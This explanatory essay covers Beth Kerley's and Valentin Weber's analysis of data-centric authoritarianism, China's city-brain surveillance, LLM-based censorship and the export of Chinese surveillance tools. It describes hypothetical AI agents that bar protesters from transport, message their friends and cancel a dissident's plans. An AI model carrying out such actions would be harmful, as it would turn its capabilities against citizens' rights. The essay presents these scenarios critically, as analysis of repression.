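# Beth Kerley on data-centric authoritarianism and China's export of surveillance technology

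## Beth Kerley's work and the meaning of data-centric authoritarianism

Beth Kerley is a senior program officer at the International Forum for Democratic Studies, the research arm of the National Endowment for Democracy in Washington. She edits and writes about how digital technology affects the balance of power between governments and citizens, and much of that work concerns China. The term data-centric authoritarianism comes from the title of a report that the Forum published on 11 February 2025. It means rule that depends on collecting, combining and analysing digital data about a population to prevent or punish dissent. Kerley edited the report, but Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, wrote it. Their arguments overlap, so it is easy to attribute a claim to the wrong person.

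### Kerley, the Forum and the 2025 report

Kerley has a doctorate in history from Harvard and used to be associate editor of the *Journal of Democracy*, which the Forum publishes. She manages the Forum's work on emerging technologies, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's biography of her for the launch of Weber's report in February 2025.

The Endowment is a private, non-profit foundation that the US Congress funds. Ronald Reagan signed it into law in 1983, a year after he promised the British Parliament to support "the infrastructure of democracy" abroad (Kirby, 2026, *Whither the National Endowment for Democracy?*). By early 2025 it was making more than 1,700 grants a year to non-governmental groups in over 90 countries. On 27 February 2025, sixteen days after Weber's report came out, the Forum announced on the Endowment's site that it would suspend activities because the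 Endowment could not access funds that Congress had already appropriated. Kerley continued to appear publicly for the Endowment, at Stanford in April and at an event on Chinese AI censorship in July.

The funding matters because it means that an American institution with a mission to promote democracy is describing its country's chief rival. Kerley's criticism extends beyond China, though. The first report on her list of publications is *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (June 2022), which Feldstein, Ferreyra and Krivokapić wrote and Kerley edited. The report found that slightly more democracies than autocracies had AI surveillance, and that companies based in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, sold such systems to governments of every kind.

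In December 2022 the Forum published a collection on smart cities, which are municipal projects that use sensors and software to monitor urban life and run services. Kerley's opening essay contains her fullest statement of the ideas in this section. Her next long piece, *Setting Democratic Ground Rules for AI*, grew out of a private workshop in Buenos Aires with Latin American researchers and activists. In October 2024 she contributed *AI for Civil Society* to a collection she wrote with Carl Miller and Fernanda Campagnucci. Around the same time she was co-editing the Forum's newsletter and a set of short essays on how governments use cybercrime laws against critics.

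Her latest publication appears to be *Autocrats' Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society*, an essay published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on 20 October 2025. The Forum has since resumed publishing, with new titles in July and September 2026, but her name does not appear in the National Endowment for Democracy's list of them. Her most recent biography, on her Tech Policy Press contributor page, still lists her as senior program officer.

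Kerley's part in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (2025) went beyond editing. In the acknowledgments, Weber thanks several members of the Forum's staff for editing and publication work, and singles out Kerley, "whose support and vision for this project were vital to its completion". In April 2024, before the report appeared, the Forum, the Hoover Institution and a Stanford research group held a closed workshop. According to Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator, one question on the agenda was how new tools might fit into "future models of data-driven authoritarianism". Kerley moderated the report's launch on 13 February 2025 and a panel on it at Hoover on 28 April. In the transcript of the Hoover event, *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future* (2025), the political scientist Larry Diamond introduces her as someone who had "helped to conceptualize"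 the report. The report's claims are Weber's, and Kerley credits them to him when she draws on them in her October 2025 essay.

### What the term covers

Weber, who also uses the term "data-driven authoritarianism", describes the practice in three steps. The Chinese Communist Party gathers many types of data from public and private sources, inside and outside China. It uses AI to extract meaning from the data. Then it turns the results into what he calls "highly customized, population-wide systems of repression, manipulation, and social control". A secret police force used to be able to watch a few people closely or many people loosely, but it needed an enormous number of staff to make surveillance both customized and population-wide.

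Communist East Germany had one agent for every 6.5 citizens, Weber reports, if regular informers and part-time spies are counted. It also had recording equipment, but an officer still had to listen to the tapes and decide what they meant. With digital data, software can sort people into categories or find a trend across a whole city without anyone reading the individual records. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, names scale, speed and efficiency as the three advantages that AI gives authoritarian leaders, and all three come from having software do this work.

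Data-centric authoritarianism differs from older forms of authoritarianism in degree. Weber says that leaders and their security services still make most decisions about public order, while algorithms offer options and sometimes carry them out. China also still uses human informants. Security services can also use digital records in the old way, reading through one dissident's messages to build a case.

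Data-centric authoritarianism is part of a wider category, digital authoritarianism, which covers any use of digital technology for repression. The wider category includes shutting down the internet on election day and flooding social media with propaganda, neither of which requires a government to know anything about particular citizens. The same is true of what the analysts Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole described in 2019 as a "Russian model", which relied mostly on repressive laws and on intimidating internet companies. Kerley described this difference at the Hoover panel. She said the Chinese authorities at first treated technology as a danger and asked how to stop the free flow of information, but later came to see it as "a map of our population that we can leverage for control".

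The boundary is not always clear. Blocking a list of banned words requires no data about the people typing them, but a language model that scans posts for anger at the political system censors and collects information at the same time. Weber concentrates on collection and analysis because targeted propaganda, restrictions on movement, and schemes that reward people for conforming all build on them.

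A more closely related term is "tech-enhanced authoritarianism", which comes from Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of the Chinese security state. Her paper *Double-Edged Sword* (Hoffman 2021), which the Forum published four years before Weber's, uses the term to describe how the Party expands its power through technology. Hoffman argues that technology strengthens the Party's long-standing methods of control rather than creating fundamentally new ones. The most important of these methods is what the Party calls "social management", the effort to shape and control society (and the Party's own members) through cooperation as well as force. Weber uses her term for the Chinese system as a whole, then focuses on one component, the data. He also puts more weight on change, and said at the Hoover panel that new technologies were "profoundly changing" the surveillance state once again. The two positions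 are compatible if the Party's aims have stayed the same while its reach has grown, which is roughly how both of them describe the history.

The political scientist Jennifer Lind's term "smart authoritarianism" refers to a strategy for keeping political control while limiting the economic damage that repression does, as she explained to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*. Despite the similar name, it differs from data-centric authoritarianism because a regime could follow it with very little surveillance data.

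### From one electricity meter to a fused record

Kerley shows how this works in daily life with an example from Hoffman, the smart electricity meter. The meter sends the utility accurate and frequent readings, which helps both the company and its customers, who pay for what they actually used. The police can search the same readings for "abnormal" patterns that might point to an "illegal" gathering.

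Suppose a flat normally draws little power after ten in the evening, and one night the meter records heavy use until two. The utility uses the reading to calculate a bill, but a police analyst with a list of flats to watch may see it as a sign of a meeting. The meter works the same way in both cases, and the householder can't tell how her data is being used. Hoffman argues that the risk depends on the intentions of whoever gets hold of the data, and very little on why the device was first installed. She adds that useful services make people cooperate, because the benefit is immediate and the drawback usually is not.

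Hoffman uses the meter to illustrate what the data permits, and does not tie it to any particular raid. Her wording became firmer. In 2021 she wrote that the readings "may help detect" behaviour that "could be indicative" of a gathering. In the version that Kerley quotes, from Hoffman's *China's Tech-Enhanced Authoritarianism* (2022), the data "can help to detect" it. The earlier wording is better for a meter on its own, since a burst of power use at midnight could also come from a new heater or relatives staying over.

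Data fusion, which means joining separate data streams so that they reveal more than each does alone, removes much of that doubt. An analyst might combine the meter reading with the locations of six phones in the same building, the names that a street camera's software puts to the faces at the door, and the fact that four of the six people belong to the same chat group. Each item has an innocent explanation, but together they give the analyst a list of names and a good guess at why those people met. In the December 2022 collection *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities*, Kerley describes Chinese platforms that already combine such sources, from accounts on the messaging app WeChat to facial-recognition cameras on the streets, to monitor individuals and predict social trends. "City brains", the Chinese systems that bring a city's data together in a command centre, apply the same principle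 to everything from traffic to public assemblies.

Because of fusion, Kerley argues, a city council can approve ten fairly harmless projects and find that it has built something it would never have accepted as a single proposal. Examining each new streetlight or energy meter on its merits and rejecting the bad ones would be enough only if the risks simply added up. Limits on any one device do little about the combined risk. Effective limits would have to cover who may join the records. In China, Weber notes, the law on personal information has given people some protection against companies but left state surveillance legally unconstrained.

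The extreme case is in Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where the authorities have subjected the Uyghur minority to mass surveillance and detention. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch, whose research Hoffman cites, found that the platform aggregates data on individual behaviour and flags "those deemed potentially threatening". Kerley calls this the most devastating use of data fusion. Weber adds that the region's digital surveillance, including facial-recognition cameras, feeds algorithmic controls on where people may go.

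A flag of this kind can do harm even if it is inaccurate. Weber says that digital data under such governments will have an enormous impact on people's lives whether or not the picture it gives is correct. This is especially true here, because an officer who receives a name has every reason to act on it and very little reason to question it. The surveillance system in Xinjiang uses much of the same equipment as smart-city projects elsewhere in China. Hoffman points out that these projects appeared much earlier, in a less visibly coercive form, and that the Party runs them to improve traffic and cut bureaucracy as well as to keep order. The authorities use the equipment differently depending on what they want from a particular population and how far they will go to get it.

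### Data in place of public debate

The uses of data described so far involve finding people. Kerley's central argument in the smart-cities essay is about a second use, finding out what people want.

Kerley's argument starts from a need that dictatorships share with other governments. They all have to keep services such as buses and rubbish collection running, and a government that does not notice when things go wrong will eventually face angry crowds. Open societies get this information from elections, newspapers, protests and complaints, mechanisms Kerley calls "messy (albeit necessary)". For an autocrat they are also dangerous, because people who are allowed to complain about the buses may go on to complain about the ruler, and will discover how many others agree. Sensors and analytics seem to offer an alternative. If cameras, meters and online monitoring can detect discontent as it forms,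 the ruler can learn what he needs to know without allowing public debate.

Kerley takes the core of this idea from an article in *Foreign Affairs* by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, who argued that authoritarians would see AI as an alternative to political participation, free of "the hassle of surveys or the political risks of open debates and elections". She extends the argument to cities, quoting research that found local officials in China using data platforms to decide whether a problem called for better services or for "more coercive forms of demobilization". Residents take no part in the choice between, for example, repairing a water main and sending the police.

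Kerley has kept to the argument since. Her October 2025 essay cites the journalists Josh Chin and Liza Lin, whose book on the Chinese surveillance state traces a decades-old ambition to use data to "engineer away dissent". Weber relies on the same book for the same point, and writes that the approach is tempting to politicians with authoritarian leanings whether or not it works. Kerley's argument also explains why rulers would want such systems, and it would hold even if none of the systems worked as their buyers hoped.

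There is good reason to expect disappointment, and Kerley takes the main objection from the same three political scientists. Machine learning needs someone to choose what the system should look for, what counts as success and how to interpret the output. In a dictatorship, the leader's ideology governs all these choices. If he believes that a minority is disloyal, officials will watch it more closely and so record more incidents. A model trained on those records will then classify the minority as a threat. The data, as Farrell and his co-authors put it, will "reflect the leader's prejudices right back at him". They expect this to lead to bad policy, then resentment and eventually unrest. Kerley agrees, and thinks citizens will grow more alienated from institutions they can neither see into nor influence. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) likewise argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that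 the technology has inherent weaknesses when authoritarian governments use it.

The objection is strong against the idea that data can replace public feedback, but much weaker against the use of data for policing. A meter can show that neighbours met, but it can't record what they would have said at a public hearing. A government can still use a surveillance system to locate angry people even if the system reveals very little about why they are angry. Farrell, Newman and Wallace accept that ubiquitous surveillance could be effective in the short term, and people could be imprisoned in that time. Their prediction of eventual unrest is also unconfirmed.

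Kerley calls automated government without public feedback "the logical endpoint of a technocratic impulse" that is common in democracies too. She draws on Ben Green's book *The Smart Enough City*, which describes how municipal officials come to see their job as picking the best tool for a goal they assume is uncontroversial, usually "efficiency". This leaves out the debate over what the goal should be. A city can make its traffic flow faster, for example, without asking whether residents would have preferred fewer cars. When officials do not ask, Kerley writes, a vendor's package deal can end up determining the public agenda, which the Canadian critic Bianca Wylie has called "the outsourcing of public governance to a for-profit actor".

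Her example from a democracy is Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned a district with heated streets and cameras running computer-vision software. The company gave up the project in 2020. By then it was facing a lawsuit over "data surveillance", a form of feedback unavailable to residents of Xinjiang. Kerley notes that it was also in economic trouble, so we cannot tell from this case whether public resistance alone would have stopped the project.

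## Four technologies that could deepen state control

Weber sorts these technologies by what they do with data. AI surveillance interprets data that a state already holds. Brain-reading devices and virtual-reality headsets create data that no government had before. Quantum computers could decrypt data that is now protected, and a central bank digital currency gathers payment records in one place. Only AI surveillance was in wide political use when Weber wrote in February 2025, and most of the harms he describes from the others are forecasts.

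### From a street camera to a police car

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company, deployed its City Brain in Hangzhou in 2016. Chinese specialists had complained that earlier smart cities were not very smart. Police could use them to find a car or a pedestrian but got no advice on what to do next, according to *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (Weber, 2025).

Suppose forty people gather outside a government office on the edge of Hangzhou. Weber's descriptions suggest roughly this sequence:

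1. Street cameras film the crowd. Some have small processors that do one narrow job, such as picking out a wanted face.
2. The cameras send their results over 5G or fibre-optic cable to a cloud-computing centre.
3. Software there links faces and phones to identity cards and handset serial numbers, which turns the crowd into a list of names.
4. The software adds other streams, such as traffic cameras, energy meters and city records, and looks for departures from the normal pattern.
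5. If the gathering passes a set threshold, the system alerts the local police. Below the threshold it may send no alert, which saves officers a trip.
6. Staff in the command centre watch the event on a "digital twin", a live model of the city that shows pedestrians, vehicles, buildings and police units.
7. The software marks the nearest patrol cars and offers options for a response. Once officers set off, it can clear a route for them through the traffic.

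Weber reports that the Hangzhou system has cut emergency response times by clearing the way for police vehicles, and that Chinese cities have used city brains to monitor illegal assemblies, river pollution and the spread of covid. He concludes that protests have less time to form before police arrive. That is plausible, since a few minutes matter a great deal when a small protest might grow into a large one, but he gives no example of police breaking up a protest this way.

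By early 2025 hundreds of Chinese cities had a city brain, and the systems have since spread beyond city limits. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025), published in October, describes data-sharing across Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei (about 109 million people) and across Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang (another 174 million). Weber writes that the Party can now monitor more than a fifth of the population on "a single pair of screens". Leaders in Beijing want this partly because cameras give them information that doesn't depend on reports from local officials, who play down riots and exaggerate successes to protect their careers.

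The figure of a fifth counts all 283 million people who live in the areas covered, not all of whom are being watched. Weber writes that cities and provinces bought systems from different firms, so these do not always work together, and police software is often incompatible with that of other services in the same city. Reports from Tibet still pass through layers of officials on their way to Beijing. The national command centre that he expects soon was still a plan. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) found hardly any earlier research on the systems' technical architecture, and Weber's evidence for the newest ones comes largely from Chinese media.

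### Language models, DeepSeek and the police

Cameras can show that people have met, but much dissent is in writing. A keyword filter blocks any post that contains a term on a banned list, and people get round it easily. During the protests against covid lockdowns in November 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper. A post praising the beauty of blank paper would have passed the filter until a censor added the phrase to the list. The filter would then also have blocked harmless posts, such as a stationery shop's advertisement for blank paper.

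A large language model processes the whole passage. Because it has learned from a vast body of text how people use words together, it can estimate whether praise for blank paper, posted on the night of a protest, expresses anger at the government. Officials can have it score every post for dissatisfaction with the political system and send the highest-scoring posts to a censor or the police. Weber says this finds unacceptable opinions more accurately than keywords do. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank he cites, reported in November 2024 that China's public sector was already using generative AI to monitor social media and manage public opinion.

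Repression may degrade the data that such systems learn from. A study whose abstract Marginal Revolution quoted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) tested this with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China. The more past censorship and repression there was, the less accurately the AI censored, because people who fear punishment stop writing what they think. Accuracy fell most during crises, when people reveal what they had been hiding. The study predates today's models, which may cope better with hints and irony but still can't detect opinions that people have never written down.

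Some analysts went further and expected censorship to hold back Chinese generative AI as a whole, because developers would have less text to train on and would have to stop their models from giving forbidden answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, released its R1 model, which performed about as well as leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Weber, whose report Kerley edited, treats the release as strong evidence that Chinese companies were catching up despite censorship. Chinese products still have political restrictions (Baidu's Ernie refuses to discuss Xi Jinping), but a model can refuse those questions and still be very good at sorting video or police files.

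For a police force, price matters as much as quality. Weber writes that DeepSeek's model costs up to fifty times less to run than OpenAI's o1. In his October article, he writes that such models can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie. Neither article names a police force that has used DeepSeek for this, and the March article presents integrating such models into city surveillance as the next step. Weber's examples of AI agents that cancel a dissident's holiday or telephone activists after a demonstration are predictions.

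The closest thing to a real case is an upgrade of the city brain that Lenovo introduced in March 2025, which can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Lenovo chose Yichang and Wuyishan to try it first. One program coordinates several AI agents, each responsible for an area such as transport or public security, while people set the goals and approve crucial decisions. In a scenario Weber labels hypothetical, an officer tells this system to prevent a repeat of a protest, and it identifies everyone who took part, bars them from public transport for two days and messages their friends to warn them off.

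Police in Hangzhou's Binjiang district introduced a humanoid robot in the same month. Such robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour and give directions but not to arrest anyone, in keeping with a police maxim about "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Weber doubts that the distinction will hold, because an officer who has to approve each action and has never seen the system go wrong will probably click "confirm" without much thought.

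### Devices that infer feelings

A virtual-reality headset tracks the wearer's eye movements and pupils to place her in the virtual scene. The same readings contain information a human observer would miss, because pupils also respond to interest and fear. Neurotechnologies measure brain activity, usually through electrodes on the scalp and sometimes through surgical implants. Software learns from examples which signals tend to accompany which mental state, then guesses the state of a new wearer.

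Weber found more experiments than deployments in February 2025. Chinese researchers had tried brain monitors on pupils in classrooms. A district court in Xiamen had held trials in virtual reality, as had a court in Colombia. In December 2023 a researcher at the People's Police University of China examined whether brainwave monitors could improve on the polygraph by helping to show whether a person under interrogation felt fear or anxiety.

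Weber describes the accuracy of current non-surgical devices as very low. Better accuracy would not solve the problem, since an innocent person in a police station also has good reason to be afraid. Unreliability may not deter buyers, since vendors in China were already marketing emotion-recognition software for interrogations even though experts generally consider it unreliable.

Companies shipped only about a million headsets in China in 2022, so few of the country's 1.4 billion people were exposed to any of this. By early 2025, police were interested in the technology, and the law allowed the authorities to obtain data from headset makers. The use of that data to single out dissenters was a forecast. Weber calls his most extreme example, the hijacking of brain implants to alter voters' memories, the most speculative.

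### Messages stored for later

Much of the privacy of online communication depends on public-key encryption, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. An eavesdropper would have to solve a mathematical problem that takes ordinary computers far too long to get the key. Quantum computers use qubits, which can exist in more than one state at a time, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve some of these problems quickly.

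A security service can copy an activist's encrypted messages now and read them once quantum computers can break the encryption, so a group chat from 2025 could become evidence in a trial in 2035. According to Weber, observers believe that some authoritarian governments, and possibly some democracies, are already collecting messages for this purpose. Switching to quantum-resistant encryption later would protect new messages but not the copies already made.

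Weber's report gave the early 2030s as the current estimate for computers that could break today's encryption. At the Hoover Institution panel in April 2025, he spoke of five to ten years. To show China's strength, he cites government investment of four times the planned American figure as of 2023, and Chinese shares of about a third of published research in both post-quantum cryptography and quantum communication. Both fields are about keeping messages secret, so the publication figures are weak evidence that China is close to building the code-breaking computer that Weber emphasises as a threat.

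### The e-CNY and the payment record

When a shopper in China pays with Alipay or WeChat Pay, a private company holds the record and the authorities have to request it. The e-CNY, China's digital currency, removes that step because the central bank issues it and can see the payments directly. Each account requires a mobile phone number, which is linked to a named person. For children and elderly people without smartphones, the account is built into their physical identity card. Officially the currency offers "managed anonymity", but the state decides how much anonymity users have.

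Weber warns that payment data could flow instantly into police systems, revealing where people go, and that officials could restrict or cut off a person's purchases. He is cautious about how much this would change inside China, where the authorities could already get records from private companies fairly easily. The e-CNY would mainly make that access easier. His later example supports this, since the imaginary AI agent uses a dissident's WeChat Pay account, rather than the e-CNY, to stop her from paying for transport. A state currency would make more difference in a country where banks can still refuse a government's request.

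In February 2025, large businesses such as the online retailer JD.com accepted the e-CNY, but the public was not very interested, and most consumers stayed with the two private payment apps. A payment record that covers only a few of a person's purchases is of limited use to the police.

Some analysts see digital payments as good for freedom. In the *Journal of Democracy*'s October 2026 issue, Rabah Arezki argues that rulers can't switch off the payments without ruining their own economies, and that the payments quietly enrich citizens. The economic harm is a good reason to doubt that a government would shut down payments for everyone. It is less of a protection for a single dissident, whose account officials could block while all the others kept working.

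### Rare threats and false alarms

Some evidence suggests that digital surveillance works. Weber's October article cites research showing that regimes which rely on digital repression last longer, although regimes that can afford it may already have been stronger. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues find in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026) that surveillance has made anonymous organising much harder in China. In Xinjiang, surveillance is so pervasive that individual precautions give activists little protection, according to an interview in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

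But the China Dissent Monitor, a project that records protests, has counted more and more of them as surveillance has grown, so the state's control is not complete. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be preventing other protests. The size of that effect is unknown because nobody can count protests that never happened.

Another weakness is that the authorities can have plenty of data and still misjudge what it means, as they did with a cycling fad among students in Henan province. In 2024 tens of thousands of them took to riding the 65 kilometres from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng at night. Weber writes that the authorities had cameras and drones and could watch the rides for weeks, yet the number of riders surprised them, and in early November they abruptly stopped the rides.

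In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian explain why prediction is difficult. Any system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off. If it is low, police catch more real opponents but also more innocent people, who become angry. Raising it reduces those mistakes, but police then miss more opponents. This "calibration dilemma" is worst when real threats are rare.

Their example is a population of a million that contains ten real threats, scanned by a system that is 99 per cent accurate. The first row of the illustrative table below shows the results for this example, assuming the system is equally accurate for threats and for harmless people. The other rows use invented figures. In the second row, a higher cut-off catches 60 per cent of threats and wrongly flags one harmless person in a thousand. In the third, police scan only a thousand contacts of known activists, and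 all ten threats happen to be among them.

| Illustrative search | People scanned | Threats caught, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 99% accuracy | 1,000,000 | about 10 | about 10,000 |
| Everyone, higher cut-off | 1,000,000 | 6 | about 1,000 |
| Activists' contacts, 99% accuracy | 1,000 | about 10 | about 10 |

In the first search, only one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. If an officer needed four hours to check each name, the list would keep twenty officers busy for about a year. The third search is far more useful to the police, which fits Anastasopoulos and Lian's concession that AI is good at confirming who someone is when the state already has a suspect. The dilemma therefore gives known dissidents little protection.

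The number of false alarms depends on the error rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A system that wrongly flagged one harmless person in ten thousand would produce about 100 false alarms in the same population. Data fusion could reduce false alarms to that level if a second, independent signal cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged by the first. However, real signals are rarely independent. For example, a nurse who works nights will have unusual patterns in both electricity-meter and street-camera data.

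The problems they identify in human behaviour are harder to fix with better technology. People who know what the system looks for leave their phones at home or talk in code. Local officials may suppress alerts when told to deliver stability, or inflate them when told to be vigilant. This undermines the hope that cameras will give Beijing an accurate view, because local officials still influence what the system reports.

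Anastasopoulos and Lian also point to China's covid health codes, the coloured phone signals that determined who could travel. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from protesting over their frozen savings. After nationwide demonstrations that November, Beijing abruptly dropped most of its covid restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash". The episode is mixed evidence for the calibration dilemma, since the Henan officials deliberately misused the system and much of the public anger was about the lockdowns themselves.

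### Who carries out the repression

Even a government that could identify all its opponents would still need a way to arrest them. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that autocrats still depend on people to carry out coercion, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran is an example of that dependence. The government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women kept defying it, and in January 2026 the regime put down a mass uprising with live ammunition and militias, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount.

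AI might also weaken this constraint. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument he made with security expert Bruce Schneier that a ruler could use AI to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to root out the officials who now leak, delay or refuse to cooperate, unless democracies build new legal protections. How much a ruler needs officers to carry out a punishment depends on the punishment. Software can cancel a train ticket without an officer's help, but in China a person still has to make an arrest.

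Weber's point that data affect people's lives "whether or not" they are accurate only partly answers these doubts. Inaccurate data can harm people, as the depositors in Henan found and as the 10,000 innocent people in the illustration would. But harming citizens does not necessarily keep a ruler safe, because false alarms also waste police time and create new grievances. Inaccurate surveillance can still help a ruler for a while through fear, because people who believe that the system sees everything censor themselves even where nobody is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff" and expect it to fade as people see the system fail, though they do not estimate how long that will take.

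## Whether China's surveillance exports carry its political practices abroad

A foreign government that buys Chinese cameras, software and command centres cannot also buy the police organisation that acts on their alerts in China. In her 2022 essay on smart cities, Kerley asked whether China's digital authoritarian model would "come along for the ride" when other governments bought equipment from vendors such as Huawei.

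At a Hoover Institution panel in April 2025, Kerley distinguished two risks. One is that the equipment strengthens repression in the country that buys it, for example when local police learn to identify protesters with facial recognition. The other is that data flows back to China, to train AI or "for other more problematic purposes". A country could face either risk without the other, since a democracy might never use its cameras against protesters but still have its citizens' data sent to China. In her 2022 essay, Kerley also wrote that a government's dependence on Chinese infrastructure gives Beijing leverage over its politics.

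Weber makes the fullest case that the exports could strengthen repression. His case holds only if the tools are widespread, poor governments can afford them, buyers can use them, and even a partial copy of the Chinese system can do harm.

### How many countries have the tools

Kerley wrote in 2022 that China had exported smart-city technologies to more than a hundred countries. Her figure comes from a January 2020 report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The figure covers cloud computing, big data and internet-connected devices, so a city that rents Chinese servers for its bus timetables could count. Weber's 2025 figure of "over eighty" countries is lower because he counts only AI used for surveillance, which makes it more useful here.

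It is also close to the count in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, which found that China supplied such technology to 83 countries between 2008 and 2021. These counts all treat a country with one contract the same as a country with a nationwide system, and none of them covers how the government uses what it bought. Weber told the Hoover Institution audience he would bet that Chinese surveillance technology is in every country in the world, but added that whether the state uses it is a different question.

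Chinese surveillance tools are widespread. Two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, had about 34 per cent of the world market for surveillance cameras in the first three fiscal quarters of 2024, according to figures Weber cites. Buyers tend to keep the tools because systems from different makers often do not work together, which makes changing supplier expensive.

### Whether poor governments can pay

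In 2019 Polyakova and Meserole argued that most regimes could not afford to import China's censorship and surveillance equipment on a large scale. They expected the cheaper "Russian model" to spread more widely.

Weber replies that even Zimbabwe and Uganda have found the money, because rulers put their own survival first. China also makes buying easier. Its companies offer free trials, state subsidies keep their prices low, and state lenders finance purchases. Ecuador paid for surveillance equipment with oil.

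The prices partly support Weber. Among the roughly 5 per cent of deals whose value Beraja and colleagues could find, the median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million. Many poor governments can raise that much, but it would not pay for anything like China's domestic system. Polyakova and Meserole may therefore have been right about the cost of the full system but wrong about how many governments would settle for part of it. Beraja and colleagues also found that countries receiving Chinese aid were no more likely than others to import China's surveillance AI. Chinese financing clearly made some deals possible, but it does not seem to explain the general pattern of imports.

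### Whether buyers can use them

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's strength in surveillance lies in its police organisation and networks of informers, which other countries cannot import. If he is right, a government that buys Chinese cameras will get much less out of them than China does.

Weber answers that other states have large security forces too. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, and Iran's Basij militia had about a million members in 2022 in a country of 89 million. China, by comparison, had fewer than one uniformed officer for every 700 people a decade ago. By these numbers, China's police force is not unusually large, but Pei's argument is about how well it is organised. If anything, a state that controls its population with relatively few officers supports his view.

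Weber's reply also works better for Iran or Cuba than for swing states, which are partly open countries with weak democratic safeguards. Many swing states never built such forces, and for them his argument relies on training. Meiya Pico, a Chinese digital forensics company, has trained police in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. At the Hoover Institution, Kerley said that advisers and training could also export ideas about how to use the technology.

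The best-known cases of such help are Uganda and Zambia. In August 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped both governments spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Weber writes that in Zambia, Huawei engineers helped local staff get into opposition members' phones after officials had tried and failed. Kerley writes that the technicians "were found to have assisted", a stronger claim than a disputed newspaper report can support. If the report is accurate, Huawei's staff supplied a skill that the police lacked. That can be disastrous for the phone's owner, but it does not make the police better organised to watch a whole population.

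Cambodia's government wanted to use Chinese technology to build its own version of the Great Firewall, the system that filters internet traffic entering China. Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator now at Stanford, told the Hoover Institution audience that the project had not succeeded, partly because Cambodia does not control its telecoms companies as China controls its state-owned ones. Weber lists the plans of Cambodia, Pakistan and Nepal for state-controlled internet gateways as a win for China, but Cambodia, at least, adopted the aim without being able to achieve it.

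Mok once argued that the firewall was very difficult to export. He still thinks so, but no longer finds it reassuring, because China doesn't have to export the whole thing. Companies such as Huawei can teach the missing skills, often under the name of cybersecurity, and a government without those skills can outsource the work.

In September 2025, a group of rights advocates and investigative reporters published an analysis of leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company. Kerley writes that the company was offering "a commercialized version of the Great Firewall" that government clients could install at will. She takes the leak as a sign of how quickly the Chinese model is spreading. It is better evidence for her view than camera sales, since a city may want cameras for traffic, but a government buys a national internet filter to block content. A packaged system would spare the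 buyer much of the engineering, but the buyer would still need the cooperation of its telecoms companies, which was Cambodia's difficulty.

### How much copying is enough

Kerley accepted in 2022 that Chinese systems might work differently outside the institutions they were built for, but wrote that they could still end up "strengthening autocrats or undermining democratic governance". Weber likewise argues that a swing state does not need China's sophistication to stop dissent on its streets.

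But Weber also reports that some governments have built vast surveillance systems without using them to draw conclusions about the population. They store the data and later use it "haphazardly and inefficiently" against particular people. These governments have imported better equipment for the old practice of pursuing known opponents. This is a smaller change than the report's title suggests, but it is serious for those opponents, because surveillance technology works best when the police already have a suspect. Such a system may also frighten people who cannot know how badly the police use it.

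Mauritius, an island democracy in the Indian Ocean, is the most detailed case in the collection that Kerley's essay introduces. In *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius?*, Kasenally describes how Huawei approached the government in early 2015 with an unsolicited bid for a Safe City, the company's security-focused version of a smart city. The project launched in December 2019 with plans for 4,000 cameras that could recognise faces and number plates, and 2,760 of them were working by 2022. It cost $455 million, about twenty times the median Chinese deal, and the Export-Import Bank of China lent the money.

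Officials waived competitive bidding to choose Mauritius Telecom as the operator. When opposition members of parliament asked about the project, the government cited confidentiality clauses in the contracts. Many regard Mauritius's data protection law as one of Africa's best, but the prime minister can override it for national security, defence or public safety. Kasenally could not establish who owns the data.

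The cameras seem to have been of little use against crime. Members of parliament and others told Kasenally that when they asked for footage of crimes in their constituencies, the police said that the cameras were not working or that they had no access to the images. The system also allegedly recorded nothing about the suspicious death of a ruling-party agent in 2020. The secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether the police are incompetent or are choosing what to release. Kasenally fears that the government, which was already arresting critics, will use the system against its opponents, but she documents no case of it doing so. Her evidence that the purchase weakened public oversight is much stronger. The cameras did not start Mauritius's democratic backsliding, which began before the system's launch.

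### What the trade figures show

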